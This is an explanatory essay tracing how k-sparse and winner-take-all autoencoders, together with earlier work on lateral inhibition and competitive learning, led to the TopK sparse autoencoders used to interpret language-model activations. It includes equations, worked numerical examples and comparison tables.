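# k-Sparse and Winner-Take-All Autoencoders as Precursors of TopK Sparse Autoencoders

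## What sparse autoencoders are and what they were built for

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer in which only a few units are non-zero at a time. Most early designs achieved this by adding a penalty for activity to the training objective. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) of the University of Toronto dropped the penalty and instead kept the k largest hidden values for each input, setting the rest to zero. They applied the method to images of digits and toys. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI adopted the rule, with credit, to study how language models work internally. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they trained an autoencoder with 16 million hidden units on GPT-4's internal activations.

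### Encoder, decoder and dictionary

The encoder turns an input vector x (a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image) into a hidden vector z. The decoder turns z back into x̂, an approximation of the input. In the notation of Makhzani and Frey:

z = f(Px + b)

x̂ = Wz + b′

Each entry of z is the value of one hidden unit. P and W are matrices of weights, and b and b′ are vectors of constants. The activation function f acts on each entry separately and may be the identity or the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants by gradient descent to lower the average reconstruction error over the training examples. The error for each example is ‖x̂ − x‖², the sum of squared differences between output and input. Training needs no labels because each input is its own target.

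Because the decoder is linear, its equation is a weighted sum:

x̂ = b′ + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

Here m is the number of hidden units and wⱼ is the j-th column of W. Each unit adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction, scaled by the unit's value. W is called the dictionary and its columns are called atoms, terms from the older field of sparse coding. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the input has entries. Makhzani and Frey's toy images had 2,048 entries, and their autoencoder had 4,000 hidden units. The ratio has since grown. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used up to 24,576 units in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) for the language model GPT-2 Small, whose internal vectors have 768 entries. Interpretability researchers call a unit a latent, or loosely a feature.

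### Why an autoencoder needs a constraint

Bengio, Courville and Vincent point out in their review *Representation Learning* (2012) that an overcomplete autoencoder can reach zero error by duplicating the input in its hidden layer, without extracting anything useful. With a linear activation function and no bias terms, any pair of matrices W and P whose product WP is the identity achieves this. Larochelle's lecture slides *Autoencoders* (2012) give the simplest example, in which each hidden unit copies a different component of the input. The surplus units can stay idle. Once the error is zero, there is no gradient to push the weights towards anything better.

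Copying also happens in practice, as Makhzani and Frey (2014) showed in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*. They trained a convolutional autoencoder with 16 feature maps on photographs of house numbers. Each feature map is a grid of hidden units that applies one small filter at every position in the image. As common safeguards against copying, they randomly deleted 20% of the input pixels and 50% of the hidden units during training. All 16 filters still became delta functions, which have a single nonzero point and pass the image through unchanged. The network held 16 copies of the image, so it could still reconstruct the image when half of the hidden units were deleted.

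The oldest way to stop an autoencoder from copying its input is to make the hidden layer narrower than the input, so that a full copy does not fit. A sparse autoencoder keeps the wide layer but lets each input use only a small part of it. For example, if an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and only 25 units can be non-zero, a code with one unit per pixel reproduces 25 pixels and loses the others. To lower the error further, the autoencoder has to learn atoms that cover patterns common to many images, so that 25 of them add up to a digit. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the atoms that Makhzani and Frey obtained look like pen strokes.

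This protection fails at two extremes. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial again as k approaches the number of entries in the input. They also describe an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active unit per input, which could give every input its own atom and reconstruct perfectly without capturing any structure. Low error with few active units therefore does not prove that the atoms mean anything.

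### L0 and the L1 penalty

The natural measure of sparsity is L0, written ‖z‖₀, which is the number of non-zero units on an input. Papers often report its average over many inputs. Gradient descent cannot lower L0 directly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that its derivative is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in a unit's value does not alter the count. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate which way to adjust the units.

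The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of absolute activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The designer must choose the coefficient λ, which sets the weight of the L1 penalty relative to the reconstruction error. L1 is an imperfect substitute for L0, the number of active units. A code (3, 0, 0, 0) has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 3, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has an L0 of 4 and an L1 of 2, so the penalty favours the code with more active units. The penalty can also be reduced by rescaling, since halving every activation and doubling every atom halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues recount that designs with an L1 penalty therefore hold each atom at length one. This prevents the rescaling, but the penalty still makes activations smaller than good reconstruction would require.

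### Sparse for each input, or sparse for each unit

L0 measures sparsity for one input at a time. Sparsity can also be measured for one unit across many inputs. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) defines population sparsity to mean that only a few features describe each sample, and lifetime sparsity to mean that each feature describes only a few samples. Either can hold without the other. The table shows two codes, A and B, for the same four inputs, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

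| | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | A, unit 3 | A, unit 4 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | B, unit 3 | B, unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs on which the unit is active | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Code A has population sparsity because each input activates exactly one unit. It lacks lifetime sparsity because unit 1 is active on every input, so its activity doesn't help distinguish them. In code B, each unit is active on only one of the four inputs, which is lifetime sparsity, but input 1 activates all four units and the other three inputs activate none. Both codes have four ones among sixteen entries, so both have an average L0 of 1, and a rule that controls only this average does not distinguish between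 them.

Units 2 to 4 of code A are never active, so they pass a loose test of lifetime sparsity while contributing nothing. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) rules this out with stricter definitions, under which exactly one output is active for each training sample and all outputs are active for equally many samples. Neither code in the table meets these definitions, but a code that gave each of the four inputs its own unit would.

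### The objections to earlier methods

Makhzani and Frey were dissatisfied with two existing ways of getting sparse codes. The older one, sparse coding, has no trained encoder. For each input x, it searches for the code z that minimises ‖x − Wz‖² while keeping the number of non-zero entries in z below a limit. Exact search is impractical, so programs either replace the limit with an L1 penalty or choose columns of the dictionary W greedily, and both take many steps per input. Learning W is also slow, because the search alternates with updates of W. One standard update, the method of optimal directions, inverts a data matrix at every step. Another, K-SVD, performs a singular value decomposition, itself a slow matrix operation, for every column of W.

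Others had already tried to speed up the search by training an encoder to predict its result. Makhzani and Frey dismissed this work on the ground that it assumes a finished dictionary. The objection looks too broad. *Representation Learning* describes one method of the family, predictive sparse decomposition, as fitting codes, dictionary and encoder together, with the objective

λ‖h‖₁ + ‖x − Wh‖² + ‖h − f(x)‖²

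in which h is the code and f the encoder. What remains of the complaint is cost. The codes h are still quantities to optimise for every training example, although a new input later needs only one pass through f.

The other existing approach was to train an ordinary autoencoder, or a related network, with a penalty on each unit's average activation. The designer picks a target rate ρ, for instance 0.05, and training compares it with ρ̂ⱼ, the average activation of unit j over the data or over a batch. The penalty, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is smallest when the two agree. Up to a constant it equals

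−ρ log ρ̂ⱼ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ̂ⱼ)

summed over the units and multiplied by a coefficient λ. This controls lifetime sparsity only. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for low-level Local Image Descriptors* (2013), which uses such a penalty, presents population sparsity merely as a hope that should follow from it. Makhzani and Frey objected that nothing guarantees a sparse code for each input, and code B in the table bears them out. With a target of 0.25 every unit in it meets the target exactly and the penalty is at its minimum, while input 1 uses all four units.

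In the winner-take-all paper, Makhzani and Frey wrote that the penalty works only for certain target rates and that a suitable λ is often very hard to find. They also wrote that it does not carry over to ReLU units, because their average activation can exceed one, where the logarithm in the formula is undefined. The ReLU problem follows from the formula, but the claim about λ rests on experience, and the paper reports no sweep of values to support it. Others also found such settings a burden, and *No more meta-parameter tuning* makes the same complaint in its title. By then Makhzani and Frey had also changed their own position somewhat. Their fully connected winner-take-all design enforces lifetime sparsity, which they had earlier called insufficient, though it does so by direct selection and without a λ.

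In 2024, Gao and colleagues adopted the k-sparse rule partly because it lets the experimenter set L0 directly, whereas an L1 penalty requires a search over λ. The Toronto papers had made a similar argument for replacing a penalty coefficient with a count of active units, but they criticised the penalty on average activation.

### From image features to the parts of a language model

Makhzani and Frey used the hidden code to classify images. They trained the autoencoder without labels, froze it, and gave its hidden activations to a simple classifier, which was logistic regression in the k-sparse paper and a linear support vector machine in the winner-take-all paper. They judged the code by the classifier's error rate. In the k-sparse paper they also used the learnt weights to initialise networks that they then trained with labels. Such methods were attractive because unlabelled images are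 plentiful and labels are scarce. A classifier of this kind combines many units at once, so no single unit has to represent anything a person could name. They also printed their atoms as small pictures and judged by eye whether they looked like strokes or edges, but the numbers in their tables are classification results.

Since 2023 researchers have trained sparse autoencoders for a new purpose, which is to interpret the activations of language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it carries a vector, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and every layer adds its output to that vector. These vectors are hard to interpret directly. Barez and colleagues explain that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which led researchers to look for directions in the whole activation space. The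 atoms of a sparse autoencoder are candidates for such directions. The input x is now the residual stream at one token, and the code z represents it as a combination of a few atoms. Gao and colleagues took their vectors from three quarters of the way through GPT-2 Small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4.

An atom of this sort is a direction in a language model's activation space, so it cannot be displayed as a picture. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers collect the passages of text that activate it most and look for what they have in common. The decoder also matters more than before. The classifiers in Toronto needed only the hidden activations, but an interpretability researcher wants the reconstruction to stand in for the original vector. Gao and colleagues test this by putting x̂ back into the language model and measuring how much its predictions worsen. They say the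 final goal is to find features that are useful for work such as interpretability, rather than to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity.

The main designs appeared in this order:

- December 2013: the k-sparse autoencoder, as a preprint and then at the ICLR conference of 2014. It keeps the k largest units for each input.
- September 2014: the winner-take-all autoencoders, as a preprint and then at the NIPS conference of 2015. They select each unit's largest activations across a batch of examples, and in the convolutional version first the largest activation within each feature map.
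- June 2024: the TopK sparse autoencoder from OpenAI, which applies the k-sparse rule to each token's activations.
- December 2024: BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest activations in a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens get more than k units and others fewer.

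## Lateral inhibition and competitive learning before deep networks

A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the k largest hidden values, so its units compete in the sense that whether one stays active depends on the values of all the others. Physiologists measured competition between nerve cells in the 1950s, and by the 1970s modellers were basing learning rules on it. Their networks differ from the later autoencoders in how they choose the winning units and in the signal used to train them.

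### Mutual inhibition in the horseshoe crab's eye

The horseshoe crab, *Limulus*, has compound eyes with many separate light receptors side by side. Each receptor sends nerve impulses to the brain along its own fibre and fires faster in brighter light. In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) recalled that he first thought the receptors were independent, but then noticed that stray light in the laboratory often lowered a receptor's firing rate. Neighbouring receptors caught more of the stray light than the receptor he was recording, and they inhibited that receptor. Physiologists call this effect lateral inhibition.

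*Inhibition in the Eye of Limulus* (Hartline, Wagner and Ratliff, 1956) describes how receptors in the horseshoe crab's eye inhibit one another through a network of nerve fibres behind them. Cutting these fibres abolishes the inhibition. A receptor is inhibited more strongly when its neighbours are lit more brightly or when more of them are lit, and the effect weakens, on average, with distance.

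Hartline and Ratliff (1957), in *Inhibitory Interaction of Receptor Units in the Eye of Limulus*, recorded from two receptors at once. In one recording, receptor A fired 53 impulses in 1.5 seconds when lit alone, and receptor B fired 46. When both were lit, A fired 43 and B fired 35. Both counts fell, but the difference between them grew from 7 impulses to 8, and the ratio of A's count to B's rose from 1.15 to 1.23.

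The inhibition that a receptor exerts depends on its own firing rate at that moment, and the other receptor is already holding that rate down. The two rates therefore have to satisfy two equations at once:

r₁ = e₁ − K₁₂(r₂ − θ₁₂)

r₂ = e₂ − K₂₁(r₁ − θ₂₁)

Here e is the rate of a receptor lit alone and r is its rate when both are lit. The coefficient K₁₂ gives the strength with which receptor 2 inhibits receptor 1, and θ₁₂ is a threshold: if r₂ is below it, receptor 2 has no effect and the term drops out. Hartline and Ratliff (1958), in *Spatial Summation of Inhibitory Influences in the Eye of Limulus*, extended the description to larger groups, in which the inhibitory terms add up:

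rₚ = eₚ − Σⱼ Kₚⱼ(rⱼ − θₚⱼ), summed over all j other than p

Such a circuit can sharpen contrast. Receptors in a bright region inhibit their dimly lit neighbours more than the neighbours inhibit them, which increases the difference in firing at an edge. Hartline described the effects in *Limulus* as mild, though. The pattern of firing still matches the pattern of light fairly closely, and dimmer receptors normally keep firing, so the code becomes more uneven but not sparse.

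### From weak inhibition to a single winner

Stronger inhibition turns the same equations into a way of choosing a winner. Take two units with inputs 10 and 8, a common coefficient K and no threshold. Since a firing rate cannot be negative, the equations become:

r₁ = max(0, 10 − K·r₂)

r₂ = max(0, 8 − K·r₁)

If K is 0.5 and both units start at their inputs, 10 and 8, subtracting half of the other unit's value from each input gives 6 and 3. Inhibition is weaker at these lower values, so the next round gives 8.5 and 5, and the one after that 7.5 and 3.75. The responses eventually settle at 8 and 4, since 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 and 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4. The stronger unit's lead has grown from 2 to 4.

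As long as both units stay active, the solution is

r₁ = (10 − 8K)/(1 − K²)

r₂ = (8 − 10K)/(1 − K²)

The numerator for unit 2, the weaker unit, reaches zero at K = 0.8, and the unit's output stays at zero for larger K. Unit 1 then returns to its full value of 10, because a unit with zero output doesn't inhibit other units.

| Inhibition strength K | Response to input 10 | Response to input 8 |
|---|---|---|
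| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5, from an equal start | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5, if unit 2 is already at 8 and unit 1 at 0 | 0 | 8 |

As the last row shows, a second steady state exists once K reaches 1.25, in which the unit with the smaller input wins. At K = 1.5, for example, a unit 2 that is already at 8 subtracts 12 from unit 1, whose input is only 10, so unit 1 stays at zero. If both units start at zero and rise gradually, the unit with the larger input stays ahead and wins. Selecting a winner by inhibition therefore takes time, and activity left over from the previous input can keep the old winner in place.

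### A learning rule for winners

This kind of inhibition determines which unit responds, and competitive learning adds a rule for changing that unit's input weights. In *Competitive Learning*, Rumelhart and Zipser (1986) trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early trainable network. Rosenblatt wanted a perceptron to divide patterns into two classes without a teacher. His first rule raised the weights on input lines that were active for patterns in one class and lowered them for the other. The weights could grow without limit, and eventually one class absorbed every pattern. He prevented this by shrinking all weights by a fixed fraction before each increase.

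Von der Malsburg (1973), in *Self-organization of orientation sensitive cells in the striate cortex*, built a model of the visual cortex that learns. He connected 338 model neurones at random to a model retina of 19 cells and presented nine light bars. A simple learning procedure was enough to organise some essential properties of single cortical cells, so he did not have to assume that the cortex starts out wired for them. Grossberg (1976), in *Adaptive pattern classification and universal recoding*, worked on a similar system. According to Rumelhart and Zipser, his network picks the largest of a set of values with a circuit in which each unit excites itself and inhibits its neighbours.

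Rumelhart and Zipser simplified these models. They arranged the units of a layer in clusters, in which every unit receives the same input lines and inhibits all the others. The unit with the largest weighted input takes the value 1 and the rest of its cluster takes the value 0. The inputs are binary patterns. Each unit j has positive weights wᵢⱼ from the input lines i, and these add up to 1. For a pattern x with n active lines, the learning rule is:

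Δwᵢⱼ = 0 if unit j loses

Δwᵢⱼ = g·xᵢ/n − g·wᵢⱼ if unit j wins

The rule removes a fraction g of each of the winner's weights and divides the total removed equally among the active input lines. Rumelhart and Zipser credit it to von der Malsburg. For example, a winner might have weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) when the first two of four lines are active and g is 0.1. Its weights first shrink to (0.36, 0.27, 0.18, 0.09), then each active line gains 0.05, which gives (0.41, 0.32, 0.18, 0.09). The weights still add up to 1, which prevents the unlimited growth that made Rosenblatt's first rule fail. They have also moved a tenth of the way towards (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), the input divided by its number of active lines, so the unit will respond more strongly to this pattern next time.

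In one set of experiments, the input was a 4 × 4 grid on which exactly two adjacent points were active at a time, which gives 24 possible patterns. A single cluster of two units divided these patterns between them. The units started with random weights, and their only information about the grid's layout came from which points were active together. After training, one unit had the larger weights on one side of the grid and the other unit had them on the other side, usually with a vertical or horizontal border between them. The split followed the layout because a unit that wins for one pair gains weight on both points, which helps it win for other pairs that share either point.

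### Why one winner per input amounts to clustering

If each input has exactly one winner, the units divide the inputs into as many groups as there are units. Rumelhart and Zipser also worked out where the weights come to rest. On average they stop changing when the amount a line gains equals the amount it loses. If all patterns have the same number n of active lines, this happens at

wᵢⱼ = (1/n) × P(line i is active, given that unit j wins)

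Apart from the factor 1/n, the weight vector of a unit is then the average of the patterns that it wins.

Competitive learning is close to k-means, the standard clustering algorithm, which assigns every data point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps. The k in k-means is the number of centres, which corresponds to the total number of units in a competitive cluster, whereas the k in a k-sparse autoencoder is the number of winners. Competitive learning makes the same kind of adjustment as k-means, but one input at a time. If the learning rate g were 1/t at a unit's t-th win, the unit's weights would equal the mean of all the scaled inputs it had won so far. With a constant g, they are a running average that gives more weight to recent inputs.

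The two methods do not always pick the same winner. For an input x and a centre w,

‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·w + ‖w‖²

so the nearest centre is also the one with the largest inner product x·w, provided that all centres have the same length. Rumelhart and Zipser note that fixing the sum of the weights keeps the lengths only approximately equal. Take the pattern (1, 1, 1, 0), which becomes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) after division by n. A unit with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) receives an input of 1, and a unit with weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) receives 0.75. The first unit wins although the second lies nearer, at a squared distance of 0.08 against 0.17.

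The stability of the groups depends on the data. If the patterns fall into distinct clusters, the same unit keeps winning the same patterns. Otherwise, each new input can shift the boundaries between groups. Grossberg proved that his similar system finds a perfectly stable classification if the patterns are sparse enough or there are enough units. Most of Rumelhart and Zipser's experiments did not meet these conditions because they had many more patterns than units. The outcome also depends on the initial weights and the order of the inputs. A unit that starts far from all inputs may never win and so never learn. Early researchers tried to solve this problem by, for example, letting losing units learn slowly.

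Clustering also occurs in k-sparse autoencoders, where Makhzani and Frey considered it a problem. They observed that when k is low, such as 15 on handwritten digits, the autoencoder spends its first passes through the data assigning individual units to groups of training images, much as k-means would. A unit that represents a whole group of images cannot represent a reusable part, such as a pen stroke.

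### What several winners can represent

With M units and one winner, there are M possible codes. Two inputs get either the same code or codes with nothing in common, so the code cannot represent partial similarity. If k units win, there are as many possible sets of active units as there are ways to choose k units from M. For 1,000 units and 25 winners, the setting that worked best for Makhzani and Frey on digits, this is about 5 × 10⁴⁹, compared with 1,000 for a single winner. Inputs that share a part can also share the unit for that part. An 8 × 8 grid has 8 horizontal and 8 vertical lines, which combine in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. A one-winner network would need a unit for nearly every combination to reproduce them all exactly, whereas 16 units are enough if each can represent one line and several can be active together.

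Rumelhart and Zipser obtained several winners per layer by dividing the layer into clusters, each with one winner. Twenty units in five clusters of four allow 4⁵ = 1,024 codes, while choosing any five winners from the same twenty would allow 15,504. The clusters also learn separately, so they may learn the same features. Rumelhart and Zipser suggested making the clusters repel one another but did not pursue the idea in the chapter.

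Letting k units win within a single competition takes more than weaker inhibition. Suppose that all units inhibit one another with the same strength K, below 1, and let S be the sum of their responses. The steady state for every unit is then

rᵢ = max(0, eᵢ − K·S)/(1 − K)

All units share the threshold K·S, and only those whose input exceeds it stay active. With K = 0.5 and inputs 10, 9, 8 and 3, the threshold is 6.75 and three units stay active, with outputs 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5. With inputs 10, 2, 2 and 2, the threshold is 5 and only one unit stays active. K controls how strict the competition is, but the number of active units still varies with the inputs. To keep exactly k units active, the threshold must fall between the k-th and the next largest input for every set of inputs.

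Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa proved in *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (1989) that a network built on the continuous Hopfield model can identify the K largest of N real numbers. In this model, units with graded outputs influence one another until the network settles. Their network has no learning rule for features and does not reconstruct anything.

Maass, in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All* (2000), compared the computational power of such a selection with that of threshold gates, simple model neurons that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise. The number of threshold gates a feedforward circuit needs to find its largest input grows with the square of the number of inputs. One k-winners-take-all gate applied to weighted sums of the inputs can replace any two-layer circuit of threshold gates with a single binary output, except on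 a negligible set of inputs. He also showed that circuits with one soft winner-take-all gate as their only nonlinear operation can approximate any continuous function. These theorems make it less surprising that the k-sparse autoencoder can work with selection as its only nonlinearity. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the resulting units will be meaningful.

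Földiák came closer to the later autoencoders in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning* (1990). His network learns its inhibition as well as its features. In simplified notation, with yᵢ for the output of unit i (0 or 1), xⱼ for input j and p for a target rate, it uses three rules:

- Input weights: Δqᵢⱼ = β·yᵢ(xⱼ − qᵢⱼ). An active unit moves its weights towards the input, as in competitive learning, but several units can be active at once.
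- Inhibition between units i and j: it grows in proportion to yᵢyⱼ − p². Two independent units that are each active at rate p would coincide at rate p², so inhibition builds up between units that are active together more often than that.
- Thresholds: Δtᵢ = γ(yᵢ − p). A unit that is active too often becomes harder to activate, and one that is active too rarely becomes easier.

Földiák trained the network on random combinations of horizontal and vertical lines on an 8 × 8 grid, and each of its 16 units came to respond to one line. The learned inhibition led the units to respond to different lines, since two units that responded to the same line would increasingly suppress each other. The threshold rule controls lifetime sparsity but lets the number of active units vary between inputs, as it should here because some images contain more lines than others.

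### Sorting and a shared error

The k-sparse autoencoder keeps the competition but drops the inhibitory dynamics. Makhzani and Frey compute all hidden values once and sort them to find the k largest. The units do not have to settle, activity from the previous input has no influence, and exactly k units win and keep their values. For the inputs 10, 9, 8 and 3, keeping the top three leaves 10, 9 and 8, whereas mutual inhibition at K = 0.5 reduced them to 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5. They also mention adjusting a threshold until only k values remain, as an alternative to sorting. This resembles the shared threshold of an inhibitory network, but a program searches for it directly.

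Learning still goes through the winners alone, because the error reaches only the k selected units. The signal they receive is different, though. In the decoder, a gradient step with learning rate η changes the atom of a winning unit j by

Δwⱼ = 2η·zⱼ(x − x̂)

where zⱼ is the unit's value and x̂ is the joint reconstruction by all winners. With one winner whose value is fixed at 1, and no constant term, x̂ is simply wⱼ. The step is then 2η(x − wⱼ), which moves the atom towards the input exactly as the competitive rule does with g = 2η. The two rules separate once there is a second winner. Let the input be (1, 1) and let two units win, each with the value 1 and with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). Together they reproduce the input perfectly, so the error is zero and neither atom changes. A competitive rule that treated each winner separately would pull both towards (1, 1). With g = 0.1 they would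 become (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), and over many such inputs they would grow alike. The shared error lets each unit account for the part of the input that the others leave over. Földiák needed learned inhibition to keep his units apart, while in the autoencoder the reconstruction term does part of that work. (In the k-sparse design the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder, so they receive a second gradient through zⱼ, which also depends on the joint error.)

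Unlike competitive learning, the autoencoder does not use a local update. In a competitive network, a unit's update depends only on its inputs, its weights and whether it has won, whereas in the autoencoder it depends on the difference between the input and the sum of all winners' contributions. Locality matters for a model of the brain, but Makhzani and Frey did not present their networks as models of nerve cells.

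Neither "k-Sparse Autoencoders" nor "Winner-Take-All Autoencoders" presents its method as a descendant of the earlier work on lateral inhibition and competitive learning. Their reference lists, with 21 and 22 entries respectively, do not include Hartline, von der Malsburg, Grossberg, Rumelhart and Zipser, Majani, Maass or Földiák. "k-Sparse Autoencoders" derives its training algorithm from sparse coding, and its conclusion calls the method "a very fast sparse coding method". The closest work in the two lists is by Coates, Ng and colleagues, on learning features with k-means and vector quantisation.

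The name "winner-take-all" is weak evidence that the second paper descends from the older competitive networks. Makhzani and Frey use the term without citing a source, and their main form of competition differs from that of the older networks. In the fully connected design, each unit's activations compete across the batch, so no unit suppresses another. The k-sparse rule is closer to the older networks because different units compete for the same input, although its name does not mention winners. The two papers show that the ideas are similar, but whether the older work influenced Makhzani and Frey indirectly remains open.

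## Keeping the k largest activations for each input

The k-sparse autoencoder and the TopK sparse autoencoder both keep the k largest hidden values for each input. They differ in their weights, biases and scale. One of OpenAI's arguments for keeping only the k largest values does not appear in the 2013 paper.

### The 2013 training algorithm

Makhzani and Frey used tied weights, which means that the encoder matrix P is the transpose of the decoder matrix W. The atom wⱼ that unit j adds to the reconstruction therefore also serves in the encoder, where its inner product with the input measures how well the two match. The activation function is the identity. For each training input x, the algorithm takes four steps:

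1. Compute the pre-activations z = Wᵀx + b.
2. Find the support Γ, the indices of the k largest entries of z, and set all other entries to zero.
3. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = Wz + b′ and the error E = ‖x − x̂‖².
4. Propagate the error back through the units in Γ only, and adjust the weights and biases.

"Largest" refers to signed values, so a pre-activation of 0.1 ranks above one of −5. A negative value can be kept only if fewer than k units have a pre-activation of zero or more.

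The gradient in step 4 treats Γ as fixed. For a selected unit j it is

∂E/∂wⱼ = 2zⱼ(x̂ − x) + 2(wⱼ·(x̂ − x))x

The first term is the decoder's update, and the second comes through the tied encoder weights. A unit outside Γ gets no gradient, because any small change in its weights leaves its value at zero.

For example, suppose x = (2, 1), k = 1, and two units have the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), with all biases zero. The pre-activations are 2 and 1, so only unit 1 stays active. The reconstruction is (2, 0) and the error is 1. The formula gives unit 1 a gradient of (0, −4). With a learning rate of 0.01, one step of plain gradient descent changes its atom to (1, 0.04), and the error falls to about 0.85. Unit 2 could have supplied exactly the missing part of the input, but its activation was set to zero, so the update moves unit 1's atom to cover that part as well.

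The same effect explains why a smaller k produces atoms that cover more of an image. On handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey found very local features at k = 100 and longer pen strokes at k = 40. At k = 10 the atoms were too global to divide a digit into parts.

Makhzani and Frey trained the networks using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. They started with small random weights and made 5,000 passes through the 50,000 training digits. One Nvidia GTX 680, a consumer graphics card, was enough for the training.

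### Selection as the only non-linearity

If all units stayed active, the encoder and decoder would combine into

x̂ = W(Wᵀx + b) + b′ = WWᵀx + Wb + b′

This is one matrix applied to x, plus a constant. It always reconstructs the average of two inputs as the average of their reconstructions, so the network cannot use different atoms for different kinds of input.

Selection removes this restriction. Using the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) again, with k = 1 and no biases, the network reproduces the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 1) exactly. Their average is (1.5, 0.5), which the network reconstructs as (1.5, 0) because it keeps only unit 1, the unit with the larger activation. The average of the two reconstructions is (1.5, 0.5).

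Among inputs with the same support, the network is still linear apart from the constant:

x̂ = W_Γ W_Γᵀ x + W_Γ b_Γ + b′

Here W_Γ contains only the k selected atoms, and b_Γ contains their biases. The autoencoder is a large collection of simple maps, one for each possible support, and the ranking of the pre-activations selects the map. The reconstruction jumps at the border between two supports. If k is 2 and the second and third largest values are 2.60 and 2.59, a tiny change in the input can swap their order and replace one atom with another. The gradient does not account for these jumps because it is computed with the support held fixed.

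Makhzani and Frey used no other non-linearity because they wanted to test sparsity by itself. Earlier methods had combined sparsity with curved activation functions, random sampling of units and various penalties, which made it hard to tell what had improved the results. The limit on active units is also the only regulariser, meaning that nothing else keeps the network from simply copying its input.

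### The TopK encoder and loss

Gao and colleagues started from an existing sparse autoencoder for language models, which uses an L1 penalty and the following encoder and decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Their TopK version keeps the decoder, changes the encoder and drops the penalty from the loss:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

In practice, the training loss includes a small auxiliary term to revive dead units. Before encoding, the mean of each input vector's entries is subtracted from the vector, which is then scaled to length one.

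The encoder centres x by subtracting the bias b_pre, and the decoder adds b_pre back. Training starts with b_pre at the geometric median of a sample of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled points. The 2013 equations give the same centring if the older encoder bias b is set to −Wᵀb′, because the newer encoder multiplies out to W_enc x − W_enc b_pre. Makhzani and Frey also wrote that their bias accounts for the mean, but they did not tie b to b′. Gao and colleagues found that a TopK model reached the same final error with or without a separate encoder bias b_enc, although training converged slightly more slowly without it.

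Separate encoder and decoder weights are a larger change. They can let a unit ignore an atom that overlaps with its own. For example, let w₁ be (1, 0) and w₂ be (0.5, 0.87), both of length one, with an inner product of 0.5. With tied weights, an input that consists only of w₂ gives unit 1 a pre-activation of 0.5. A separate encoder can instead give unit 1 the weights (1, −0.58), which still respond to w₁ with 1 but to w₂ with approximately 0. The 2013 network can't do this because its weights are tied, so it depends more on atoms that barely overlap. Gao and colleagues still initialized each encoder direction parallel to its atom, which lowered the reconstruction error substantially.

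They also rescale every atom to length one after each training step, as is common when training with an L1 penalty. There, rescaling prevents the model from reducing the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening atoms. TopK training has no such penalty, so rescaling is optional, but they kept it because it slightly lowered the error. The 2013 training algorithm does not rescale atoms, and Makhzani and Frey assume atoms of length one only in a theorem. With tied weights and no biases, doubling an atom's length doubles its inner product with every input, so a unit with a long atom is more likely to be among the k largest. Doubling the length also makes the unit's contribution to the output four times as large, so training to minimize reconstruction error limits this advantage.

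Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU in their TopK code to guarantee that no activation is negative, but training runs with and without it were indistinguishable, because for reasonable k the k largest values are almost always positive. Selection is therefore effectively the only non-linearity in the TopK design too.

| Component | k-sparse autoencoder (2013) | TopK SAE (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | Wᵀx + b | W_enc(x − b_pre) |
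| Weights | Tied throughout training | Separate, with parallel directions at the start |
| Biases | b in the encoder, b′ in the decoder | One shared b_pre |
| ReLU | None | In the code, with almost no effect |
| Length of atoms | Free | Reset to one after each step |
| Loss | Squared error | Squared error, plus a small term for dead units |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight |
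| Hidden units | 1,000 for digits, 4,000 for toys | Up to 16 million |
| Training data | 50,000 digits or 20,000 toy images, 5,000 passes each | 40 billion tokens for the largest model |
| Hardware | One GTX 680 | Largest model split into 512 parts |

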